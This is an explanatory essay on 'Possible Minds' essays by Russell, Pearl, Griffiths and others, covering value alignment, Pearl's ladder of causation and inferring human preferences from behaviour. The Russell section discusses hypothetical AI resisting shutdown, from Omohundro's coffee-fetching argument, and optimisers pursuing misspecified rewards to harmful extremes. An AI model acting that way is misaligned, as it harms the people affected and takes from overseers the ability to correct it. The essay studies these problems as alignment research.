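# Pearl, Griffiths, Dragan, Dennett and Wolfram on AI in "Possible Minds"

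## What is "Possible Minds", and what were its authors asked?

*Possible Minds: Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI* is a collection of essays on artificial intelligence (AI) by scientists, engineers, a philosopher and a few people from the art world. John Brockman, a literary agent who founded the online salon Edge, commissioned and edited them, and Penguin Press published the book on 19 February 2019, according to Penguin Random House's *Possible Minds* (2019). The collection takes as its starting point *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned general readers about what machines might do to their societies.

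Five of the 25 essays deal with what a machine can understand and whose purposes it serves. They are by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, the roboticist Anca Dragan, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Stephen Wolfram, a scientist who runs a software company.

### How the book came about

Brockman had followed AI since the 1960s but lost interest in the 1980s, when a Japanese national computing programme that had frightened American researchers failed. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Demis Hassabis and his colleagues at the British company DeepMind, renewed his interest. It used deep learning, which trains a network made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. For each example, a training program measures how far the network's output is from the right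 answer and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can recognise a cat in a photograph without a programmer having specified what a cat looks like.

Brockman (2019) recalls in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* that in April 2016 he hosted a dinner in London for Hassabis, the physicist David Deutsch, and a group of novelists, musicians and film people. That September he took a group with longer experience of the subject to Washington, Connecticut. There Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, said that Wiener's worries about the culture and about the commercialisation of science were all returning, and that the group should do Wiener a favour and rewrite his book.

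After more dinners, Brockman commissioned the essays with a loose brief. In his introduction to the book, he leaves it to each author whether to mention Wiener. He asked them to bear in mind Wallace Stevens's poem "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird" and the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man feels one part of the animal and they cannot agree on what it is.

### Wiener's two warnings

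Wiener thought the machines of his near future would be too weak to run anything by themselves. In 1950 he feared that a small elite who owned them could use automatic control to treat everyone else as parts of a mechanism. He wrote fiercely about this in the first edition, naming churches, financiers, the FBI and the heads of great laboratories, and warning that a new fascism might arise that depended on governing machines. Under pressure from his peers, he published a milder edition in 1954 without the original closing chapter.

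Wiener's other warning was about the machine's instructions. In 1950 he hinted at it by comparing the machine to the djinn in the bottle, who grants wishes but has no duty to grant them sensibly. After Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play checkers better than he did, Wiener (1960) stated the warning directly in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a four-page paper in *Science*. He argued that before we start a machine we cannot effectively interfere with, we must make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we "really desire". His example was a machine for war games. If the rules for scoring a victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules even if the country is lost.

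The 1950 warning covers a tyrant with a perfectly obedient machine, while the 1960 warning applies just as well to a kind and careful owner, who may still fail to say what he wants.

### Russell on the purpose put into the machine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, took the title of his chapter, *The Purpose Put into the Machine*, from that sentence of Wiener's. The chapter is the book's plainest account of what researchers now call the alignment problem, and much of it follows his earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

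In AI, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later paper on similar themes, applies the word to people, robots, software and corporations. Dennett uses it more strictly, for things that can be moved by reasons. A reward function is the rule that scores outcomes and so sets an AI system's goal. In Russell's notation, R(s, a, s′) is the score for getting from situation s to situation s′ by action a, and the agent tries to maximize its total score over time. For backgammon the function is short. Every move scores zero until the game ends, and the ending scores between −192 and +192, depending on the kind of win or loss and on the doubling cube. A reward function for an afternoon in the garden is harder to write, because smelling a rose is worth something, but not a hundred times in a row.

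Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Russell complains that AI researchers, like economists and statisticians, have studied how to achieve objectives but have said little about where the right ones come from. Someone simply specifies the objective, and it can be the wrong one, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

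This can easily go wrong. One of Russell's examples is a household robot that cooks the family cat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's maker gave it a reward function that counts only the nutrition in a dinner. The lentils in the cupboard score 30 and the cat scores 80, so the robot cooks the cat. The family would also have given the lentils 30, but would have scored the cat at 80 minus about 10,000. The robot has not malfunctioned, and a more intelligent robot with the same reward function would just cook the cat sooner. Adding a rule against cooking cats would not stop the robot from cooking the neighbour's rabbit.

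Leaving a quantity out of the objective is therefore worse than giving it a low priority, because an optimiser may push the missing quantity to an extreme for a small gain in what the objective includes. Russell imagines a system that removes the acid from the oceans but uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere in the process. The problem remains with deep learning, because engineers still choose the score that training improves, even though they no longer write the behaviour by hand.

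Russell uses an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro to explain why we might not be able to just switch an AI off. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, even without a survival instinct, because a robot that is off cannot fetch the coffee.

Russell spends much of the chapter answering objections, briskly and sometimes scornfully. To those who think it is too soon to worry, he replies that when to start depends on how long a remedy takes to build as well as on when the trouble will arrive, and that nobody would put off thinking about an asteroid due in 2067. Others object that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. He answers that "smarter than gorillas" would then mean nothing either, yet gorillas still have reason to fear humans.

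Russell's more important exchange is with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, another contributor. Brooks thinks a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answers that nobody can infer the goal of checkmate from a chessboard, since the same board and pieces can be used for other games. This is a good reply to anyone who expects intelligence to bring the right values with it, but it is weaker against Brooks, who can say that a machine able to outwit people must know what they would object to. Russell also needs the premise that this knowledge wouldn't change what the machine does. He gets this by definition, because a machine that maximises a fixed objective counts nothing outside that objective as a problem. His argument therefore depends on the assumption that people will build such machines.

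Russell's proposal is to stop building them. The machine should aim only at satisfying human preferences, should begin uncertain about what those are, and should treat human choices as evidence about them. Russell's chapter works through a toy case. Harriet likes paper clips and staples, and her happiness with p clips and s staples is

θp + (1 − θ)s,

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. Robby the robot makes the stationery but does not have the value of θ, and starts by treating every value as equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two clips, two staples, or one of each. Robby then makes 90 clips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

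When θ is 0.49, Harriet slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, Robby's best response is 90 staples, which are worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, Robby's best response is 50 of each, worth 50. (Fifty of each is the best batch whenever θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9.) Both players are working for Harriet's reward, but only she knows θ, so she gains by choosing a move that teaches Robby about it, even though the two staples themselves would be worth slightly more to her.

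Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let its owner switch it off. Suppose a plan has an even chance of being worth +10 or −6 to the owner. Going straight ahead is worth 2 on average, while letting the owner check the plan first and switch the robot off if the plan is bad is worth 5. The robot therefore gains by waiting, provided the owner judges well. It would gain nothing by waiting if it had no doubt about the plan.

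Russell admits that owners often judge badly. One of two chess players usually loses without meaning to, so a robot that took every move as a sign of what the player wanted would misunderstand the loser. People also want incompatible things, and some enjoy the suffering of others. Russell expects that robots will need much better models of human thinking before they can learn from what people do, and Griffiths and Dragan write about this gap. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) still holds that fixed objectives will become steadily less workable as AI moves into the real world. At a public seminar on the book, he said that the purpose we put into a machine has to be the one we desire, "otherwise we're toast", words that appear at the top of Long Now's *The purpose that we put into the machine*.

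### Who was alarmed, and about what

The publisher's description of the 2020 paperback of Brockman's *Possible Minds* divides the best-known contributors into those deeply concerned about AI, including its danger to human existence, and those who take a very different view. Much of the disagreement is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every area.

Among the worried contributors, Russell expects that machines with badly specified objectives may resist correction. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, foresees a runaway process that "will likely kill everyone", according to the summary that Brockman (2019) posted with the contents of *Possible Minds*. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark wants researchers to analyse in advance what could go wrong. He counts a perfectly obedient superintelligence among the dangers because it would carry out whatever its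 owner wished.

On the other side, the psychologist Steven Pinker finds no law that turns intelligent agents into "ruthless megalomaniacs", and he trusts open societies to use technology sensibly. Brooks focuses on the present, where companies take away people's privacy through contracts that nobody reads. Dennett thinks we can have intelligent tools without making artificial colleagues, and worries more that people will come to depend on the tools.

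This division is too simple. Brooks describes the current situation as more pernicious than the worst of Wiener's fears, though he is alarmed about Wiener's 1950 warning and not much about his 1960 one. Russell could accept Pinker's remark about megalomaniacs and still hold his own view, because the robot that protects its off-switch so that it can fetch coffee has no ambitions.

### What reviewers made of it

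Reviews were mostly positive. Kirkus said readers would "not find a better introduction", and *Foreign Affairs* called the book "a fascinating map of AI's likely future", a line that Edge (2019) reprinted. Kelsey Piper, who reviewed it for Vox in *How will AI change our lives?* (2019), was by turns intrigued, fascinated and alarmed. She read *Possible Minds* alongside a second book of expert views and noticed how little the experts agreed on, even in their definitions. Survey estimates for the arrival of human-level AI ranged from 20 years to two centuries away. She wrote that this looked, at best, like "many blind men grasping at the same elephant", in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Brockman had given his authors the same parable as a guide, but Piper used it as a criticism, arguing that this much disagreement among colleagues about a possible catastrophe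 is itself a warning.

The philosopher Evan Selinger (2019), in *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, was harsher and found Pinker's optimism naive. He also objected that Tallinn called the debate over unemployment and biased algorithms "stunningly parochial", and that Tallinn saw that corporations pursue their own interests but didn't ask how to limit their power. Selinger wished Brockman had prioritized political economy when choosing authors. The objection is fair to most of the book, though not to Brooks. Many of Wiener's successors wrote about the machines rather than their owners, who had been Wiener's first concern.

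### AI then and now

When the authors finished their essays, AI was impressive at some tasks but not others. Piper's review opens with systems that played strategy games, wrote news articles, folded proteins and showed grandmasters new moves in Go. At a debate on the book in March 2019, moderated by Brockman, the philosopher David Chalmers said that machines were beginning to outperform people at recognising speech and images, that self-driving cars worked only within limits, and that general human intelligence would not arrive in the next twenty years. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, wrote in his chapter that robots could not tie their own shoes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected, in a remark on the page for Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*, that statements about what AI "is" and "cannot do" are "dated almost before they are uttered".

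In late 2026, general-purpose deep-learning models hold fluent conversations, write working software, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and prove new mathematical theorems.

Pearl asks whether a machine that only fits data can understand cause and effect. Griffiths asks what a machine must know about human behaviour before it can infer what people want. Dragan asks how engineers should include the people around a robot in the definition of its task. Dennett asks whether anyone should make artificial agents when tools would do, and Wolfram asks where purposes come from.

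## Can a machine that only fits data understand cause and effect?

Judea Pearl became known in the 1980s for Bayesian networks, diagrams that let a computer reason with probabilities, and later built a mathematics of cause and effect. In his essay in *Possible Minds*, *The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines*, he makes two criticisms of deep learning. The first is that it is opaque. It usually gives the right results, but when it doesn't, nobody can tell whether the problem is the program, the method or a change in the world. The second is that it is curve fitting, meaning that it finds a function to match observed data without modeling what produced them. Pearl argues that we cannot learn from curve fitting what will happen if we act, or what would have happened if we had acted differently.

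These complaints are independent. A program that any engineer could read might still capture only correlations, and people reason about causes quite well even though nobody can read their brains. Only the complaint about curve fitting is supported by a theorem.

### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions onto the three rungs of what he calls the ladder of causation. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), he gives each rung its own formula.

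The bottom rung is association, written P(y|x), which is the probability that Y has the value y given that we observe X to have the value x. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can work out how much more likely from its receipts.

The middle rung is intervention, written P(y|do(x)), which is the probability of y if we set X to x ourselves. On the first rung, observing a low barometer reading raises the probability of a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not, so P(storm|do(low reading)) is the ordinary probability of a storm.

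The top rung is the counterfactual, written P(yₓ|x′, y′), which is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was actually y′. Pearl gives the example of Joe, who left college after two years and earns a certain salary, and asks what he would earn if he had finished. Courts ask this kind of question when they decide whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's actions.

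A model that can answer questions on one rung can answer those below it, but not those above. Observation alone can't always predict what an experiment would show, and even an experiment can't always answer counterfactual questions. Imagine a trial in which half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Both explanations fit the results, however many patients take part. Yet a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway under the first explanation, and would have recovered without the drug under the second.

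### A shop that raised its prices

In *AI Can't Reason Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) describe a drugstore that hands its pricing to a machine-learning program called Charlie. In the store's records, changes in the price of toothpaste are not correlated with changes in sales, so Charlie recommends a higher price. A month later, sales of toothpaste, floss and cookies have all fallen. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so customers had no reason to go elsewhere, but Charlie raised the price when competitors had not.

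Some invented numbers show the size of the mistake. Suppose that rivals raise their prices in half of all weeks, and that 90% of the shop's own past rises fell in those weeks. After a rise, sales hold up 80% of the time if rivals rose too, and 20% of the time if they did not. Among past weeks with a rise, the share in which sales held up is

P(hold|rise) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Now let Charlie choose its weeks at random. Rivals will be raising their prices in only half of them, so

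P(hold|do(rise)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

The second sum is an instance of the adjustment formula, P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x, z)P(z), where z is what the rivals do and the sum runs over every possible z. It weights each case by how often rivals raise prices in general, while the first sum uses how often they raised prices when the shop raised its own.

Both sums use the same records, but the records alone can't show Charlie which sum is right. Suppose the rivals had been copying the shop, instead of the shop copying them. A price rise would then bring a matching rise from rivals 90% of the time, and the correct forecast for do(rise) would be 74%. Weekly records that don't show who moved first would look the same either way. Pearl says of a three-variable diagram of the same shape that the data can neither refute nor support its arrows. Someone has to know how prices are set in this town,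 or try a few rises at random and see what happens.

Pearl argues that a program that optimises some property of the observed data is still on the bottom rung, however clever its training objective. Deep-learning researchers sometimes object that their networks do more than fit curves, since they hold back some data to check that a network has not merely memorised its examples. Pearl's reply is plainly right for Charlie, because a network that predicted the held-back weeks perfectly would still predict 74%.

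### What the theorem rules out

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, turned this into a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates it formally. A higher rung "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true causal model about the lower rung must also agree with it about the higher rung. Lower-rung data would then be enough. The theorem is that the true models for which this happens have measure zero, so Charlie's trouble is the normal case. Models that collapse do exist, but the chance of picking one at random is zero, like the chance of a dart landing on one exact point of a line.

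The theorem applies to any learner, not just a neural network, that has only lower-rung data and makes no assumptions about how the world works. A statistician with nothing but the weekly table would face the same limit as Charlie. A learner can overcome the limit by getting higher-rung data or by making such assumptions.

Scientists routinely draw causal conclusions from data by adding assumptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes how they rule out some causal models in advance, either from expert knowledge or because the excluded cases look negligible. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat the need for such assumptions as part of what distinguishes the subject from ordinary statistics. Pearl has never denied that assumptions are needed. He wants people to write them down as a diagram so that others can dispute them.

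The condition about data is the more interesting one for AI, because the systems that came after Pearl's essay learn from text.

### Learning causes from books

In January 2023, Pearl (2023), in *Causal Inference (CI)*, still said that deep learning could never acquire causal reasoning by fitting data. By September he had partly changed his mind. Interviewed by his co-author in Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said he had been forced to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal information. For example, a text might say that patients who were given a drug in a trial recovered faster. A network that learns to predict that sentence is fitting data, but the sentence reports the result of an intervention.

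Pearl tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from his and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* (2018). A captain signals, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner be alive if the first rifleman had not fired? At first the program digressed into warnings about the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, and Pearl's clarification that each rifleman always fires on the signal and that one shot is enough to kill, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead because the second rifleman would have shot him. Pearl graded this answer A+.

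This is weak evidence that ChatGPT could reason about causes, because the puzzle comes from the first chapter of a well-known book and Pearl helped it a good deal. Pearl nevertheless concluded that ChatGPT had no causal model and would have to start from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He gave no example of it failing such a problem.

Pearl's later explanation is better than his 2023 remark that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore". On The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*, he said that language models don't break the rules of the ladder, because they take in the causal models of the people who wrote the articles. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to language models. Pearl was still unimpressed with them, and in *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl* he described their output as a "salad of rumors".

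In a December 2020 talk that he posted on his blog, Pearl defined "deep understanding" as the ability to handle all three rungs, whatever the system is made of. He also thinks that faking causal intelligence amounts to having it, because a system without a causal model would need an impossibly large memory to store all the answers. He makes an exception for language models because they can take the answers from the internet.

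The exception covers less than he suggests, because a model can copy an answer only if somebody has already answered a similar question. AI systems in late 2026 routinely find out why a new program crashes, change one line and predict that the crash will stop. The causes they have to work out are new, even if their general knowledge came from books. It would be odd to say that they have no grasp of cause and effect in this work, though they may have a poor one elsewhere.

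Pearl would like a harder test, in which a machine gets raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, can run some experiments, and has to do science without reading articles in which humans have already interpreted the evidence. This would be a fair test of whether a machine can discover causes from scratch, but a strange test of whether it understands them, because very few scientists would pass without having read anything. Pearl would reply that babies do something like this with the toys in their cribs.

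### Four-year-olds and blickets

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, wrote about those babies in chapter 21 of Brockman's collection. Smithsonian magazine published an excerpt titled *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?* She contrasts bottom-up learning, which finds patterns in data, with top-down learning, which starts from a hypothesis about what produced the data.

Gopnik uses spam as an example. A bottom-up filter learns from millions of labelled emails that a message mentioning Nigeria and a million dollars is probably spam. Gopnik once got an email from the editor of a *Journal of Clinical Biology* who wanted to publish her work. It had none of the usual signs of spam, but she worked out the scam from that one email because she knew that some journals charge their authors, that swindlers appeal to vanity and greed, and that she did no clinical biology. She had a model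 of the process that generates spam, the kind of model Pearl says curve fitting lacks.

Children seem to combine both methods. Gopnik's laboratory gives them a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are put on top. Even eighteen-month-olds who see that two red blocks work, but a green and a yellow one together do not, grasp that the blocks have to match, and will pick two blocks of the same shape to set it off. Children also experiment by putting blocks on the box to see what happens, which is intervention, Pearl's middle rung. Gopnik (2021), in *Causal Models and Cognitive Development*, says that causal models combining probability, intervention and counterfactuals have played a part in hundreds of studies of this kind.

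Gopnik and two of her students later gave a version of the task to language models, as Wladawsky-Berger (2023) recounts. Four-year-olds explored the machine by trial and error and easily worked out which blocks made it go. The models got a script describing each event the children had seen, followed by the same questions. The researchers thought the models might extract the answer from the billions of words in their training data, but no text had ever described these particular machines. Gopnik said that GPT-3 "bombed".

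The result is mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and today's systems are far stronger. The comparison was also uneven, because the children could try things while the models could only process text. Gopnik would probably say that this difference is her point. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she discusses AI as a way of passing on what people have already learned, which makes it more like a library than a child. But unlike a library, many AI systems can now do the equivalent of putting a block on the box to see what happens.

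### Machines that act

Pearl places reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards, at "level one and three-fourths". He grants that such a program learns from interventions. A chess program, for example, can find that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. But he says the program can infer nothing about a third move it has not tried, and cannot predict the effect of combining two actions it has only taken separately.

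This is too strong, because programs such as AlphaGo choose good moves in positions nobody has played before, so they infer something about moves that nobody has tried. Pearl and Mackenzie allowed in their 2018 article that machines could reach higher rungs in games such as chess, where the rules never change. The main dispute is about settings where the rules change.

Richens and Everitt (2024), two researchers at Google DeepMind, proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps doing well when its surroundings change must have learned at least an approximate causal model.

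Their proof infers the agent's causal model from its choices. Suppose a forecaster bets each week on whether a shop's toothpaste sales will hold up, and wins a dollar for being right. Somebody fixes both the shop's price and its rivals' prices high, which gives sales an 80% chance of holding up, so the forecaster bets that they will. Somebody then warns the forecaster that, with probability q, the shelves will be empty and sales will collapse. The chance of sales holding up is now (1 − q) × 0.8, and a good forecaster changes the bet once this drops below one half, at q = 0.375. An observer who saw only that the bet changed at 0.375 could work backwards to the 80%. By fixing other variables and finding more switching points, the observer can recover the causal diagram behind the payoff, along with its probabilities.

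The assumptions are demanding. The agent must know which change has occurred and must do nearly as well as possible under a large set of such changes. If it falls slightly short, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causal links. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The result holds for "almost all" environments, excluding some finely balanced ones. The agent's decision also must not affect the environment, so the result can apply to a forecaster but not to a robot that changes its surroundings.

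A follow-up removed that last restriction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that act on their surroundings in pursuit of goals with up to n steps. Write P for the true probability that an action in one situation leads to another situation, and suppose the agent achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability of success. Then anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch what it does can estimate P with an error no larger than

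√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and about 0.07 for goals of 101. The method offers the agent either-or goals. For example, a maintenance robot's choice between repairing a machine and fetching an engineer shows which it is more likely to manage. An agent whose goals extend only to the next step need not have a model at all, and even one with longer-term goals can be badly wrong about rare events.

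For agents with long plans, the theorem contradicts Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no inner copy of it. The theorem assumes that the environment has fixed rules and a finite number of possible situations, and that the agent can see its current situation in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their situation.

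These results support half of Pearl's view. An agent that copes with change needs a causal model, as he has always said, but nobody has to draw the diagram and build it in, because a network that learns to cope will have acquired the model along the way. Richens and Everitt add that the limits on learning causes from data still apply, so a network that has only passive data cannot become robust in their sense unless those data happen to determine what causes what. The recovered models also reach only the middle rung of Pearl's ladder, which covers what actions lead to. As the drug trial shows, knowing that can leave much undecided about what would have happened otherwise.

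### Would a causal machine be easier to read?

Pearl objects to opaque systems partly because they are hard to repair. In *Engines of Evidence*, Pearl (2016) says that when something goes wrong, the user should be able to look inside the system and find the fault. Bayesian networks allowed this. If a carmaker changed the fuel pump, an engineer could change only the part of the network that described the pump.

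People often answer that brains are opaque too, and that we employ human helpers without understanding their neurons. Pearl partly agrees, since brains prove that opaque systems can do marvellous things. But he says we can forgive our ignorance of other people's brains because they work the same way as ours, so we can ask a colleague why she did something and make sense of the answer. Pearl (2021) similarly argues in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* that a machine must deliver whatever it infers to its users in the language of cause and effect, because that is how people organise what they know.

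Language models now speak that language, which considerably weakens the reply. Anyone can ask one why it changed a line of code and get a sensible causal explanation. But that explanation may not match what happened inside the network, and an engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know whether it does.

The AI researcher John Wentworth doubts that Pearl's own diagrams would do better. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he takes a standard example in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, and either can wet the sidewalk. The diagram looks clear because of labels like "rain" and "sprinkler", but the mathematics doesn't use them, and the same diagram could describe how exercise and room temperature affect someone's sleep. If the labels were random strings, working out what each node stands for would be the same problem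 as working out what a neuron in a network stands for, and Wentworth thinks we are no better at solving it.

One reader who agreed with Wentworth's main point still thought the title went too far. Five unlabelled nodes are easier to understand than five thousand, and causal models today are usually small. Labels are also more informative than Wentworth allows when a person has chosen the variables. In the shop's diagram, the node for rivals' prices gets its numbers from the rivals' price lists, so its label is true. His objection is strongest against a causal model large enough to run a household robot, where a program would have to invent most of the variables. Such a model might be as hard to understand as any neural network.

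Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the internal parts of a network represent, have found recognisable concepts inside large models. As of late 2026, they still usually cannot trace a particular mistake to a part that an engineer could fix. The method of Richens and colleagues instead recovers an agent's model of its world from its choices alone. In their experiments, it worked even on agents that were much less competent than the theorem assumes. But someone has to identify and label the possible situations beforehand.

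Pearl no longer asks for the whole machine to be transparent. In an October 2020 post on his blog, he wrote that once a causal model has determined what to estimate, an opaque algorithm can safely do the estimating. In the drugstore example, a person would draw the arrow from rivals' prices to the shop's own, and Charlie would estimate the 80% and the 20%.

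## How can a machine work out what people want?

A machine can observe only what people do, which depends on their habits, mistakes and lack of time as well as on what they want. Russell left open how a robot could learn preferences from such evidence. In his chapter of *Possible Minds*, *The Artificial Use of Human Beings*, Griffiths argues that the robot would need a good model of how human minds produce behaviour.

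Griffiths imagines an assistant that plans your meals and orders your groceries. It notices that you enjoy dessert more than the rest of dinner, so it plans meals of only dessert. You correct it, and it learns that you like protein. It has also heard you complain about having no free time and seen how much time your dog takes up, so it looks up recipes for dog meat.

The assistant was right about the dessert, the protein and the dog, but it wrongly assumed that people want as much as possible of whatever they enjoy and want to be rid of whatever they complain about. A language model of late 2026 would not suggest either menu, because its training text includes many examples of people complaining about dogs they love. The problem is harder when people's behaviour misleads everyone, including the people themselves.

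### Working backwards from a choice

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and inferring the reward function behind it. People do this all the time. If a colleague buys unsalted nuts from a machine full of chocolate and crisps, we infer that she is hungry and likes healthy food.

To infer what a person wants from what they do, a program needs a generative model of behaviour, which gives the probability of each possible action given the person's goals and beliefs. In his Edge talk *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, Griffiths (2017) described such a model as a set of predictions about how people with particular beliefs and goals will act. The program compares these predictions with what the person did to infer their beliefs and goals.

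The most common model treats people as noisily rational, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain. People usually choose the better option, but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. In symbols,

P(action|want) = exp(U(action)) / Σ exp(U(a)),

where U is the value that someone with that want places on an action, and the sum runs over all the actions available.

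Suppose a diner picks cake over salad. A sweet-lover values cake at 2 and salad at 0, while a health-seeker values cake at 0 and salad at 1. Before dinner, the program considers the two types equally likely. A sweet-lover would pick cake with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, and a health-seeker would pick it with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. The chance that this diner is a sweet-lover is therefore

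0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77.

Now suppose the waiter wheels the cake past the table. A better model might add 2 to the cake's pull on both types of diner to account for temptation, without changing what they want. A sweet-lover would then pick cake 98% of the time and a health-seeker 73% of the time, so the chance that a diner who picks cake is a sweet-lover falls to 57%.

More data can make a program with the wrong model more confident of the wrong answer. Say the diner has cake at seven dinners out of ten, about what we would expect from a tempted health-seeker. From the same ten dinners, the program without temptation in its model now calculates a 95% probability that she is a sweet-lover, while the program with temptation calculates a probability of more than 99% that she is a health-seeker.

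### Why people don't read four thousand reviews

Griffiths wants the better model to be as general as the economists' theory of perfect rationality and as realistic as the psychologists' long list of biases and rules of thumb. Perfect rationality makes predictions about any situation, but many of those predictions are false. The biases and rules of thumb describe people more accurately, but you can't tell from the list which of them will matter in a new situation.

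Griffiths's candidate is bounded optimality, an idea he credits to Russell. A bounded-optimal person decides in the way that best balances good results against the time and effort spent thinking. Someone who needs a toothbrush does not study all four thousand listings on Amazon, because a slightly better toothbrush isn't worth an afternoon of searching.

Some apparent biases make sense on this view. People overestimate the risk of shark attacks, and Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, another Edge talk, explains why this can be a good use of limited thought. Suppose a swim has a 0.999 probability of being pleasant, which is worth 1 to you, and a 0.001 probability of a shark attack, which is worth −2,000. On average the swim is worth about −1, so you should stay on the beach. But if you imagined five possible outcomes at their true frequencies, you would miss the shark 99.5% of the time and go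 in. Griffiths cites a mathematical result that the best way to use a few samples is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much you would gain or lose. The shark then has a weight of 2 against 0.999 for the pleasant swim, so it comes to mind two times out of three, and you make the right decision even though you exaggerate the danger.

People's actions don't always show what they want. A machine that understood this would not conclude that a nervous swimmer dislikes the sea. Griffiths also imagines a superintelligent system that watches people fail to cure cancer. Unless it allows for our limited minds, it might infer that we are not very interested in a cure.

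After the 2019 talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked about people who eat too much sugar and fat even though they know it is bad for them. He said their problem wasn't a shortage of computation. Griffiths replied that he did not claim to explain all such behaviour. This is a significant concession, because Axelrod's example is like that of the diner with the cake. Bounded optimality does not provide the 2 for temptation, so a machine would have to get it from some other part of psychology.

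Few programs have even the part that Griffiths offers. According to *Estimating cognitive biases* (2025), standard methods still assume that people act optimally or nearly so, because this assumption lets researchers build algorithms that scale and generalise.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of watching can fill this gap. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's irrationality. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to work out both p and R from it.

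The proof is short. Any reward function can be paired with a planner p that produces π whatever the person wants. Each such pair fits the behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more data would not help.

Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails too. Among the simplest explanations are that the person wants exactly what they do and always gets it right, and that they want the exact opposite and always get it wrong. More generally, we can replace the true reward function R with −R, and the true planner with one that aims for the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the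 same. The reversed explanation takes barely more computer code than the true one, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their negation.

They also argue that the true explanation is much more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to account for the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this claim as a conjecture and argue for it mostly qualitatively.

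The tempted health-seeker and an untempted person who values cake at 2 and salad at 1 both choose cake with probability e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 at every dinner. A good assistant should hide the cake from the health-seeker and serve it to the other person, but it can't tell them apart from their choices alone.

One reply is that cognitive science can supply the missing assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann partly agree. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and so must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Bounded optimality could be one of these. But Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could apply it in practice, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. That objection is a good one against explaining sugar cravings by what kept our ancestors alive, but weaker against the shark example, which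 relies only on the swimmer's own wish to survive.

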